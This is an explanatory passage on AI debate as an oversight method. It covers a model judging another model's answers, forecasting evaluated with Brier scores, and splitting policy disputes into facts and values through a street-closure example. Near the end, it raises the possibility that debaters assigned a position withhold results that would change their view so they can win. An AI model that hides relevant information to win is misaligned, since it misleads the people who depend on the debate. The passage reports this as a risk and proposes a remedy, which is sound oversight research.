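Nobody has yet tested the procedure with people. The simulations in the paper use a second model in place of the person and don't apply the acceptance rule, so they measure only how well ordinary questioning separates right answers from wrong ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A judge that looks useful on one set of questions can be worthless on a harder one, so the four-way test has to use questions from the intended use.

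### Questions without an answer key

The guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements, though they say dialogue may still help with these. The four-way test can't cover them either, because nobody can count the wrong answers.

A controversial question can still have an answer. The COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used were about matters of fact, however strongly people felt about the pandemic. Debate features can present evidence and give a verdict on such questions, as with the one about the lease.

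Forecasting questions also have answers, but they are only known later. Suppose two debaters discuss whether a central bank will cut interest rates by December. One puts the chance at 70% and the other at 40%, and both agree that November's inflation figure will matter most. The product can show the user both probabilities and which figure to watch. If the bank cuts rates, the debaters' Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.36. One result proves little, since unlikely things happen, but after a few hundred forecasts the maker can see whether debates produce better probabilities than a single model.

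Policy questions usually mix facts with values. Suppose a town is considering closing its main street to cars. A verdict of "close it" would hide the fact that the debaters disagree about several different things. A more useful result would list them:

| Point of disagreement | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will shops lose sales? | Fact | A trial closure, with similar streets for comparison |
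| Will traffic move to nearby streets? | Fact | Traffic counts before and during the trial |
| Does "lose sales" refer to the first month or the first year? | Wording | Agreeing on a period |
| How large a loss is a quieter street worth? | Value | No measurement, so the residents or their council have to decide |

One way to separate facts from values is to ask each debater what it would recommend if the facts turned out a certain way. Suppose Alice expects sales to fall by 3% and would close the street if they fell by less than 5%. Bob expects them to fall by 10% and would close it only if they fell by less than 2%. They seem to disagree about sales, and a trial could show who is right.

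If the trial finds a fall of 1%, both would close the street, and if it finds 8%, neither would. But if it finds 4%, Alice would still close it and Bob still wouldn't. They would agree on the facts but disagree about how much a quieter street is worth, and a judge who declared a winner would only add a third opinion. If the town knows the two limits in advance, it can also judge whether a trial is worth paying for. If everyone already expects a fall of between 2% and 5%, the trial is unlikely to end the argument.

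Debaters with assigned positions may refuse to name any result that would change their positions, because naming one could make them lose the debate. A neutral model can instead present the hypothetical cases to debaters without assigned positions, and reward them for exact answers rather than for winning. A person should still review the list, because a model may present a value judgement as a fact. For example, "The closure will harm the town" sounds like a prediction, but it depends on what counts as harm.

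A maker can test these lists even though the debates have no winner. People on each side can report whether the debate gave their actual reasons and whether it left out anything important. For factual disagreements, the maker can use past cases, such as towns that have tried closing a street. The maker gives the debaters only what people knew before the trial, then checks whether the evidence they asked for was the evidence that later changed people's minds.
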